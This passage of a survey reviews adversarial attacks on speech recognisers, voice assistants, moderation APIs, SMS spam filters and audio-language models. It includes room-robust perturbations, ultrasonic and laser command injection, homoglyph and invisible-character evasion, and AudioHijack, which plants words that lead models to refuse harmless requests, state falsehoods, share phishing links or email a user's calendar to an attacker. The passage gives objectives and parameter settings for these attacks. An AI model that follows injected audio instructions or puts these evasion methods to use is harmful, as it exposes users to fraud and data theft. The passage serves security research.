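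| Altered features, any errors | Whisper-small | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 42.1% word error rate |
| Altered features, any errors | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 39.8% word error rate |
| Language-model guidance, any errors | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | up to 19.1% word error rate |
| Language-model guidance, any errors | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | within about 1.5 points of the normal 4% |
| Muting sound, empty transcript | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-base, small and medium | 0% silenced |

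The attack guided by a language model still had some effect on HuBERT, perhaps because HuBERT is similar to Wav2Vec 2.0. The attack that altered features transferred to models with less similar designs. Those features came from a third model, trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, and changing them may affect properties of speech that many recognisers use.

The muting sound failed even on other sizes of Whisper. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the end marker has no sound of its own, so each model can represent it differently, whereas every model has to learn roughly the same sound for "zoo". Training one sound on four English-only models at once helped only partly. The best such sound silenced the tiny model 95% of the time and the medium one 98%, but had no effect on the two sizes between them.

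A chosen sentence is harder still because every character has to survive the move to the new model. Suppose a planted sentence has 30 characters and each one independently has a 90% chance of coming out right. The whole sentence then succeeds about 4% of the time:

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

An attacker who only wants an error in the transcript would succeed the other 96% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why a perturbation that often causes transcription errors can still rarely produce the exact text an attacker wants.

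Earlier research that Xie and colleagues cite also found that targeted attacks were unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. Olivier and colleagues found an exception, but they measured success rates by individual words, not complete sentences.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how well their sounds transfer to commercial services, but one of their demonstrations suggests that a sound made for Whisper did not work on Zoom's recogniser. They used a sound to plant an instruction in the transcript of a voice assistant that runs on Whisper, while Zoom transcribed the same conversation. The instruction reached the assistant but did not appear in Zoom's transcript. Liu and colleagues took its absence as a sign that people would not hear the instruction, but it is weaker evidence for that.

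## Experiments with commands played through the air

A perturbation that works in a sound file often fails when a loudspeaker plays it, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone change the sound. Qin and colleagues' masked attack, for example, failed every time in tests with simulated echoes. Some researchers responded by designing perturbations that still work after these changes. Others played a whole spoken command, instead of adding a small perturbation, in a form that people can't understand or can't hear.

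### What a room does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker's membrane can't move fast enough to reproduce sudden spikes, and both loudspeakers and microphones weaken very low and very high frequencies. In between, the sound reaches the microphone directly and also bounces off walls and furniture. If *x* is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, the microphone picks up

$$y_t = \sum_k h_k\, x_{t-k} + n_t$$

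Here *h*<sub>k</sub> is the strength of the sound that arrives *k* samples late, and *n* is background noise. The sequence of *h* values is the room impulse response.

A reflection that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about a hundredth of a second later, which is 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Suppose this echo is half as strong as the direct sound, and the perturbation adds 0.001 at one sample and −0.002 at the sample 160 places earlier. At the later sample, the perturbation adds 0.001 + 0.5 × (−0.002) = 0 to what the microphone picks up, so the echo has cancelled it. A spoken word is much louder and lasts for thousands of samples, so the same echo rarely makes it unrecognisable.

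Moving the microphone changes the whole impulse response, so a perturbation tuned to one spot may fail at another. The attacker also can't control exactly when the recording starts, and so can't control where the recogniser's short windows divide the sound.

### Optimizing over many rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for one perturbation that works in many simulated rooms:

$$\text{minimize}\;\; \sum_{r} L\big(\text{room}_r(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda \times \text{audibility}(\delta)$$

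*L* is the loss for the chosen sentence *t*, and *λ* sets how heavily the attack penalizes sound above the masking threshold. A change that lowers the loss in one room but raises it in most others increases the total, so the search rejects it.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated more than 700 rooms at once. Each was a box with one curtained wall and a block representing a sofa, and the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone varied. The simulation also cut off frequencies below 50 and above 8,000 hertz, roughly as cheap audio equipment does, and shifted the start of the recording at random. The program raised *λ* each time the network output the chosen sentence in every simulated room.

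Protopopov then played each finished attack ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop:

| What the simulation included | *λ* | Exact transcripts out of 10 | Word error rate | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 44% | 1.0 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 4 | 9% | 11.5 |
| No loudspeaker or microphone limits | 0.15 | 2 | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 1 | 24% | 5.0 |
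| No rooms | 0.15 | 0 | 87% | 1.1 |

Simulating rooms made by far the largest difference. Ten playbacks are too few to tell four successes from two, but the word error rates differ in the same direction.

Protopopov expected a stricter limit on audibility to make the attack less reliable, but found the opposite. The improvement may be due to extra searching rather than the masking itself, because the attack with *λ* = 0.15 had more than eleven times as long to adapt to the simulated rooms as the one with *λ* = 0.

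Making the attack quieter took more computing time, because the number of steps grew exponentially as *λ* rose, and 10,000 steps took more than two days. Protopopov gave up well before *λ* reached the intended value of 1, and the perturbations still sounded like noise.

### Commands that sound like noise

An attacker can also make the command itself sound like noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) reduced a spoken command to the kind of frequency features that recognisers commonly use, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone, which left out much of what people rely on to understand speech. They didn't know which features Google's recogniser used, so they adjusted four settings by trial and error. They stopped when the software still recognised the command and they believed people would not understand it.

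For "Hidden Voice Commands", researchers played three commands in a conference room of 12 by 6 metres, about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 that used Google's recogniser. The commands were 15 decibels louder than the background noise, which came from recordings of places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Separately, online workers listened to the commands and wrote down what they heard.

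| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, garbled | People, normal speech | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The garbled "Call 911" failed because people understood it better than the phones did, although the researchers had judged it unintelligible before the test. However, the workers could replay each clip as often as they liked, so someone who heard a command once in passing would probably understand less than they did. The phones stopped recognising speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

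Carlini and colleagues made far less intelligible commands for Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose internal workings they knew. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames. They shortened each one to about four, which was often sufficient for Sphinx but too few for people to understand. At first these commands worked only when given to Sphinx directly as files. To make them work through the air, the researchers used a real loudspeaker instead of simulating rooms. Their program played each attempt, compared the recorded features with the target features, and corrected the next attempt.

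Producing one command this way took 32 hours. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 playbacks, from half a metre away and with almost no background noise. Only 1 of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning of such a command. But the search had fitted the sound to one loudspeaker.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, needed neither the long search nor any knowledge of the model. They used only signal processing. The frequency features that most recognisers use leave out phase, which describes how the waves line up in time. The software first calculates two numbers for each frequency, *a* and *b*, and then keeps only

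$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 5. Two very different sound waves can therefore produce the same features.

The researchers tried reversing the samples within windows as short as a millisecond, randomizing the phase, adding high tones that recognisers filter out, and speeding up the speech. Reversing short windows worked best. It barely changes the features, but it breaks up the smooth wave, so people hear harsh noise. The researchers found a version that worked on a commercial service in fewer than ten queries.

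The researchers played the results through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone and tested seven recognisers, including Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's. Six received four commands each and together transcribed 20 of the 24 correctly. The seventh, DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its samples correctly. One of the six, a version of Kaldi, had failed on its first four commands, and they replaced these with less distorted ones.

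Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argued from research on hearing that people wouldn't understand the commands, and they chose the worst-sounding versions themselves. The "Call 911" mistake shows how unreliable such judgments can be. A bystander would certainly hear the sound but might not notice that it contains a command.

### Speech carried on ultrasound

People can't hear ultrasound, which lies above 20,000 hertz, and microphones in phones and smart speakers are supposed to ignore it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, showed that many of them instead turn it into ordinary speech. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real microphone adds a small part that is proportional to the square of that sound:

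$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* and makes its strength rise and fall with the voice signal *m*(*t*):

$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Because the square of a cosine is half of one plus a cosine of twice the frequency, the squared part becomes

$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2 = \frac{B}{2}\big(1+2m(t)+m(t)^2\big)\big(1+\cos(4\pi f t)\big)$$

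The device then filters out everything at ultrasonic frequencies, which leaves

$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1+2m(t)+m(t)^2\big)$$

This contains a constant, the voice signal *m*(*t*) at strength *B*, and some distortion from the squared term. If the voice signal is a 400-hertz tone with an amplitude of 1, the microphone produces that tone at strength *B* and an unwanted 800-hertz tone at *B*/4. Reducing the amplitude to 0.2 shrinks the unwanted tone to a twentieth of the wanted one, but also makes the wanted tone five times weaker, so noise can drown it out more easily.

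In this attack, the recogniser correctly transcribes the speech it receives, so a more accurate recogniser would not stop the attack and might make it more effective.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. They counted an attack as successful only if the device got every word right. The greatest distances for some of the devices were:

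| Device | Waking the assistant | Giving a command |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | not tested | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | failed |

The iPhones all ran Siri, so the large differences between them came mostly from their microphones and circuits. Noise also limited the attack. An Apple Watch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. A portable version, built from a phone and a few cheap parts, worked only within 27 centimetres.

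Some assistants also respond only to their owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried to wake it with 89 others, and 35 worked. In a parallel project, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported success in every attempt on an Android phone from three metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo from two metres.

Turning up the volume extends the range only to a point. Loudspeakers distort sound much as microphones do, so a strong ultrasonic signal starts to produce audible speech at the loudspeaker itself. Attackers can avoid this by dividing the signal among many speakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an array that reached 7.6 metres.

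That array had 61 speakers and needed bulky equipment. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) replaced it with 12 small speakers behind a 3D-printed structure that strengthens the ultrasound and blocks audible leakage. The device fits in a travel bag. Across 12 phones and smart speakers, it had an average range of 8.85 metres with a success rate of about 76%. Without the structure, the device's speakers reached 2.72 metres. When the target phone was in the pocket of someone walking briskly, the range was 4.1 metres.

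Ning and colleagues also asked 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 to listen in a very quiet room. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds, but only within half a metre of the device.

### Ordinary loudspeakers and lasers

Most phones and computers can't play the frequencies that DolphinAttack usually needed, but they can play sounds just below 20,000 hertz. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, used this range to attack voice assistants. Their project page, *What is NUIT?*, gives the range as 16,000 to 20,000 hertz and lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana as targets. The attacker can send the sound over the internet and have the victim's phone play it, attacking the assistant on that phone or on a nearby device. This requires no special equipment, and the attacker doesn't have to be in the building.

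The lower frequencies make the attack easier to hear, at least for young people. Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18,000 to 20,000 hertz because children can still hear sounds in that range.

An attacker can use light instead of sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at a device's microphone and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command, and the microphone responded as if to sound. Part of the effect came from light striking the microphone's chip, since covering the chip with opaque resin stopped the signal when the laser was aimed there. The laser still worked when it hit the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound, probably because the light made the membrane vibrate.

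Sugawara and colleagues tested laser attacks on 17 devices and required each device to recognise four commands three times in a row. At close range, the laser power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. With 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, they controlled a Google Home and an early Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. Phones were harder to attack, with a range of only 5 to 10 metres even at 60 milliwatts. The attack also worked through closed windows, but it requires a clear view of the microphone and careful aiming.

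### How the attacks compare

| Attack | What it exploits | Equipment | Greatest range reported | What a bystander hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation trained on many rooms | The model's weights | Portable loudspeaker | Not given | The original recording with noise |
| Garbled speech, weights unknown | Features that people and machines use differently | Ordinary loudspeaker | 3.5 m | Garbled speech |
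| Garbled speech, weights known | The model's weights | The loudspeaker used in the search | 0.5 m | Noise |
| Signal processing alone | Discarded phase and other detail | Ordinary loudspeaker | 0.3 m | Harsh noise |
| Ultrasound, 2017 bench equipment | The microphone's squared term | Signal generator, amplifier and ultrasonic speaker | 1.75 m | Nothing |
| Ultrasound, 2025 portable device | The microphone's squared term | 12 small speakers and a printed structure | 8.85 m on average | Nothing beyond 0.5 m |
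| Laser | The microphone's sensitivity to light | Laser, lens and tripod | 110 m | Nothing, though a visible beam leaves a spot |

The ranges don't rank the attacks precisely, because the researchers defined success differently. The 0.3 and 0.5 metres are test distances, not measured limits.

The attacks on models can use cheap loudspeakers, but they always make some noise and may fail against a new recogniser. The attacks on microphones can be silent and need no knowledge of the recogniser, but most require special equipment near the target or in sight of it. Near-ultrasound is the exception, which arguably makes it the most practical of the silent attacks, although children may hear it.

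### Which weaknesses remain in current devices

Recent devices were still vulnerable to attacks that exploit the microphone's squared term. Ning and colleagues attacked devices including an iPhone 14 Pro, which carried out 90% of commands from 9.2 metres, and a fifth-generation Echo Dot.

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound through a tabletop from a small transmitter fixed underneath. Solids carry different frequencies at different speeds, which smears the speech, so their program altered each command in advance to compensate. They tested six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command. At least half of the commands still worked from 158 centimetres away on a wooden table and 113 centimetres on fibreboard. Objects on the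 table, which block ultrasound travelling through the air, made little difference.

Near-ultrasound commands also still work. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary microphones continue to convert near-ultrasound into a signal in the audible range.

This weakness seems avoidable, since the iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted ultrasonic commands in 2017. But later iPhones were vulnerable. Voice matching, which lets an assistant check who is speaking, makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. In both 2025 studies, the researchers imitated the owner's voice, and Liu and colleagues' program needed only about five seconds of recorded speech to do it.

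Sugawara and colleagues tested lasers only on devices from 2020 or earlier, so their results don't show whether manufacturers have since shielded microphones from light.

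## Tests on spam filters, moderation services and voice agents in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked models running on their own computers. A product may clean its input first, use a model that outsiders know nothing about, or check a message's sender as well as its text. Researchers who test products can therefore rarely calculate an attack from the model's weights, and they often can't tell why an attack worked or failed.

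### Perspective and other text services

In February 2017, Google and its affiliate Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity from 0% to 100%. They had trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people, and *The New York Times* planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested it through its demonstration website for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*.

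In one test of a moderation service, researchers took nine abusive phrases that the service's website offered as examples and altered the offending words, for instance by doubling a letter, swapping two letters or putting a dot inside a word. The average toxicity score fell from about 85% to about 14%. In one phrase, a single dot lowered the score from 86% to 2%.

Hosseini and colleagues also negated the same phrases, for example by changing "stupid" to "not stupid". The average score fell only to 76%. Perspective evidently relied heavily on certain words, so an attacker only had to make those words unrecognisable.

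The test used only nine phrases, and the attack involved trying different alterations until one worked. Perspective was somewhat more resistant to random misspellings. But an alteration that disguised a word in one phrase was likely to disguise it in others, so an attacker could collect successful misspellings and reuse them.

Google changed Perspective several times after this test, but it is unclear whether the changes fixed the problem. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes great improvement over three years, but it is about false alarms on harmless comments that mention race, religion or gender. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested the service after a 2022 model update and still found serious shortcomings, but its toxic comments were hard to recognise because of their meaning, not their spelling.

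Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will then be able to repeat the 2017 test on the live service. Researchers have also used Perspective's scores for measurement, and in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for such research from the closure.

In *Fall of Giants*, a broader test of commercial services, Pajola and Conti (2021) added zero-width characters to 1,094 hateful tweets and sent them to 12 text services run by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They altered only the words that VaderSentiment, a free sentiment analyser, rated as negative. The light version of the attack put one invisible character in the middle of each of these words, and the heavy version put one between each pair of adjacent letters.

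The table gives median results for 11 of the services. For the translators (English to Italian), the score measures how closely the translation of the altered tweet matches that of the original, with 1 for an exact match. For IBM's Tone Analyzer, it measures the overlap between the emotions detected before and after the attack.

| Service | What the score measures | Unaltered | Light attack | Heavy attack |
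|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | Offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | Negative sentiment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | Negative sentiment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | Negative sentiment | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | Negative sentiment | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
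| Amazon Translate | Match with original translation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | Match with original translation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google Translate | Match with original translation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | Match with original translation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| IBM Tone Analyzer | Overlap in emotions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The twelfth service, IBM's Personality Insights, inferred a different personality from the tweets after each version of the attack. Pajola and Conti concluded that the attack affected all 12 services except Amazon Comprehend, eight of them strongly.

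In a separate demonstration, Pajola and Conti added 15 invisible characters to "I wanna kill you", and Google Translate turned it into the Italian for "I love you". They had not aimed for that translation, as their method could spoil a translation but gave them no control over the result.

The two moderation services resisted the attack fairly well. A website that hid every comment Perspective scored above 0.8 would still have hidden the typical altered tweet. But the test may understate the services' weakness, because a tweet can be hateful without containing many words that a sentiment analyser counts as negative. Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits instead of relying on a word list, and they got Perspective to pass some toxic sentences.

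Pajola and Conti could only guess why some services resisted the attack, but tests on their own sentiment classifiers suggest one explanation. A network that read whole words labelled 6% to 7% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and about 37% after it. A network that read single characters and discarded unknown ones mislabelled less than 6% both before and after. The moderation services may work in a similar way, since they have to handle misspelled comments.

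All four companies knew of the problem by the time Pajola and Conti submitted their paper, which doesn't mention any fixes. Deleting invisible characters before classification would have stopped this attack. The scores in the table are for the services as they were around 2021, and a company can change the model behind a service without changing the service's name.

### Spam filters on phones

An attacker's altered text message passes through the sending phone, the network and the receiving phone before it reaches a classifier, and any of them might remove or damage the alteration. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, checked whether this happens before they tested any filters.

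Researchers sent messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, by SMS and by RCS, its internet-based successor. For each kind of edit, they sent ten messages to each phone by each route. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones. Reordering marks did not, because the sending phone's messaging app corrupted them while the message was being composed. Reordering had made models perform worse in laboratory tests, but a spammer could not have used it in this setup.

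Salman and colleagues tested three spam-filtering apps with their default settings: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. In a test with thousands of messages and no attack, Mezo missed 8% of spam and flagged 4% of legitimate messages as spam. SMS Shield missed 27% of spam, and VeroSMS missed 24% and flagged 13% of legitimate messages.

The attacks used 300 spam messages and nine kinds of edit. Visible edits could affect only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, and misspellings could change at most one character per keyword. Links, email addresses and phone numbers had to stay unchanged because a spammer needs them to work. For the invisible characters and homoglyphs, the researchers used code published by Boucher and colleagues.

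The table shows the percentage of spam that each app caught and the results for two classifiers that Salman and colleagues trained. "Other misspellings" covers inserted, deleted and swapped characters, and look-alikes such as a zero in place of an "o".

| Detector | Unaltered | Space inside keywords | Other misspellings | Replaced words | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
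| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 59.4–66.2% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 60.4–69.8% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 58.3–70.4% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Researchers' BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 95.2–96.9% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Researchers' fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7–73.5% | 70.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |

Based on these figures, the attack success rate against Mezo was at least 52% with invisible characters and 54% with homoglyphs. Putting a space inside each keyword was almost as effective, so a spammer who didn't mind the message looking slightly odd would have gained little from using special Unicode characters against this app.

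The researchers' BERT model caught at least 94% of the spam after every visible edit, such as misspelling, perhaps because its roughly 57,000 training messages included real spam with odd spelling. It also coped with invisible characters, which BERT's standard tokenizer discards. But it caught only 41.3% of the messages with homoglyphs, about the same as the apps, although it had been far more accurate than they were on unaltered spam. High accuracy in an ordinary test is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will handle homoglyphs.

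With 300 messages, chance alone can move a percentage near 50% by five or six points in either direction. The three apps' results under the homoglyph attack are therefore too close to rank, but chance cannot explain Mezo's fall of 48 points.

Results for some of the other models are harder to interpret. A RoBERTa model that Salman and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face caught 99.7% of the 300 messages before the attack and 17.6% after either invisible characters or homoglyphs were added. But the same model had caught only 68% of spam in the larger test, from which the 300 messages were supposedly a random sample. Chance can't explain the gap, so the model's detection rate before the attack is uncertain, and so is the size of the drop. For Mezo and the researchers' BERT, the two tests agree closely.

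Salman and colleagues also tested three online spam-detection services, built for email or general text, on unaltered messages. Spam Hunter missed 85% of the spam and OOPSpam missed 69%, so an attacker would often not need to disguise a message to get it past either one. Plino missed only 17% but flagged 65% of legitimate messages as spam.

To test only how the filters judged the text, Salman and colleagues sent the messages from a newly registered SIM card, so the apps had no record of the sender. In everyday use, filtering apps may also check a sender's number against blacklists or look up links, and phone networks block senders who show suspicious patterns, such as sending many similar messages. A message with homoglyphs could still be blocked because of its sender's number or its link. These checks matter most against bulk spam and may do little against a scammer who uses a new number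 and a new link.

The test also used only one SIM card in one country, and other networks may alter Unicode characters in transit. It didn't cover the spam filters built into Google's and Apple's own messaging apps, which many people rely on. Salman and colleagues reported the results to the developers of the apps and services six months before publication but received no reply, so it is not known whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

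### Planting words in a voice assistant's answer

Near-ultrasound commands, such as those in *Uncovering the unheard* (University of Texas at San Antonio, 2023), exploit a device's microphone. Attackers can also target newer voice assistants through the language model behind them. Many of these assistants use an audio-language model, which takes sound as input and can answer or act on it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues built AudioHijack, an attack on such models.

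In the AudioHijack scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording that an attacker has altered, such as a song, a video or a recorded meeting, and asks a question about it. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, but alters the sound so that the model begins its answer with words the attacker has chosen.

Those words can affect everything that follows because, like Whisper, the model builds on what it has already generated. If the answer begins by agreeing to download a file, the model is likely to continue as though the user had asked for the download. Some assistants can also use tools such as email or web search by generating a request in a fixed text format, which other software carries out. An attacker who controls the generated text can therefore trigger an action.

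Like earlier attacks on speech recognition, AudioHijack uses the gradient, but some audio-language models make it hard to calculate. These models split the sound into short segments, compare each with a list of stored patterns, and pass on the closest pattern's number as an audio token. A small change in the sound usually leaves the closest pattern the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped.

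Chen and colleagues got round this by replacing the single choice with a weighted mixture when they calculated the gradient. If *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from the sound to pattern *k*, the weight of that pattern is, leaving out a random term,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-d_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

The constant *τ* controls how evenly the weights spread over the patterns. Suppose two patterns are at distances of 1 and 2, and *τ* is 1. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If a change in the sound moves the distances to 1.1 and 1.9, the first pattern is still closer, but the weights become about 0.69 and 0.31. The attacker can detect this progress towards the second pattern and continue in that direction.

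An attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, and a recording tuned to one question often failed with others. Chen and colleagues therefore trained each recording on 100 different questions and instructions. They also increased the model's attention to the recording, because in failed attacks most of the attention had gone to the user's words. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input when it generates the next piece of text.

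To hide the perturbation, they made it resemble an echo instead of added noise. They divided the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and gave each one a slightly different artificial echo, starting from the impulse response of a real room. The program then adjusted the echoes to minimize

$$L_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{echo}} + \beta \max(\kappa - W,\, 0)$$

*L*<sub>answer</sub> falls as the attacker's chosen words become more probable. *L*<sub>echo</sub> rises as the sound differs more from the same recording with a natural echo. *W* is the average attention on the recording, and *κ* is the minimum the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues set *α* to 1, *β* to 50 and *κ* to 0.015. At an average attention of 0.010, the last term adds 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 to the total, and above 0.015 it adds nothing.

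Researchers tested AudioHijack on 13 open models, using questions not used in training. The attacks tried to make a model respond that it heard nothing, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a different persona or misuse a tool. Average success rates for each type of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. For attacks that did not involve tools, three language models judged whether the answer showed the intended behaviour.

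SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates of only 15% to 42%. It has 1,000 audio tokens, while two other models that convert sound into tokens have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues think the small set left the attack too few options. Because its tokens are coarser, a slight change in the sound is also less likely to produce a different token.

Three of the models could use tools. An attack designed to make them look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

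On Voxtral Mini, recordings trained on many questions succeeded at least 77% of the time with new questions, compared with 18% to 65% for recordings trained on a single pair of questions. The extra term for attention raised the success rate of recordings trained on many questions by 1 to 14 percentage points.

Most of the altered recordings lasted 15 seconds. A 15-second attack on the small model Gemma 3n succeeded 97% of the time when placed in a one-minute clip, but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Doubling the attack's length to 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute clip to 89%. On two graphics processors, preparing the attack took 32 minutes for the one-minute clip and 107 minutes for the ten-minute clip.

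Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible in their title, but they measured its quality with software and ran no listening tests. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 29 decibels for speech, but they calculated it by comparing the altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo. Someone who knew the original might well notice that it now sounded as if it came from a different room, though a first-time listener would have less reason to be suspicious.

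### Results on Microsoft's and Mistral's models

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as commercial services. Two had closely related versions that anyone could download, so the researchers prepared the attacks on those versions. For the third, Mistral's larger Voxtral Small, they used recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which processes sound with the same component but passes the result to a different language model.

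| Intended misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are lower and more uneven than those on the open models, and they still overstate the attack's overall success. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues chose 50 attempts that had already succeeded on their own copy of a model. The table therefore shows how often a successful attack carried over, whereas an attacker's overall success rate would also count the attempts that failed on that copy. With 50 attempts, the margin of error can reach about 14 percentage points in either direction.

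The attack requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one, so it couldn't have been prepared this way for a company's model with no published relative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings made for one family of models don't work well on another.

The researchers reported the problem to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, according to the technology news site Futurism. Microsoft did not announce a fix, but replied that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further protection when they build a model into an application.

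Microsoft's objection is partly fair. The researchers sent sound files directly to the models and defined the email, calendar and download tools themselves. A finished application could require the user to approve every email, which would stop the calendar attack unless the user approved it by mistake. But approval would not stop attacks that make the model say something false or refuse a request, and Microsoft gave no evidence that existing applications have protections that stop AudioHijack.

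Chen and colleagues didn't test complete devices, so their experiments don't support Futurism's scenario of a smart speaker picking up an attack from a video playing in the background. Perturbations that work as audio files often fail when played through a loudspeaker in a room, and an attack made of carefully adjusted echoes could be especially sensitive to the room's own echoes.

### When an attack carries over to another model

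Whether an attack transfers from one model to another matters more for products than for laboratory models, because an attacker usually has to prepare an attack on a product using another model. Salman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liping Yuan and colleagues, which found that for text, the tokenizer influenced transfer more than the network's design, word vectors or size did. Attacks can also transfer from one model to a second but not from the second to the first.

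Since some tokenizers discard invisible characters but few can undo a homoglyph, homoglyphs are more likely to cause trouble for several models at once.

The SMS experiments fit this explanation. Salman and colleagues gave the same altered messages to seven classifiers they had trained, with different designs and tokenizers. Between 1% and 3% of the messages with misspellings or replaced words got past all seven, as did 4% of those with invisible characters and 15% of those with homoglyphs. Individually, the classifiers missed between 28% and 93% of the messages with homoglyphs. A spammer who doesn't know which filter a recipient uses can expect some messages to get through, but can't count on any particular message doing so.

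Targeted attacks on speech recognisers rarely transfer from one model to another, even when the models are very similar. AudioHijack's results on commercial models are consistent with this, because two of the three targets were closely related to models with published weights and the third shared the component that processes sound.

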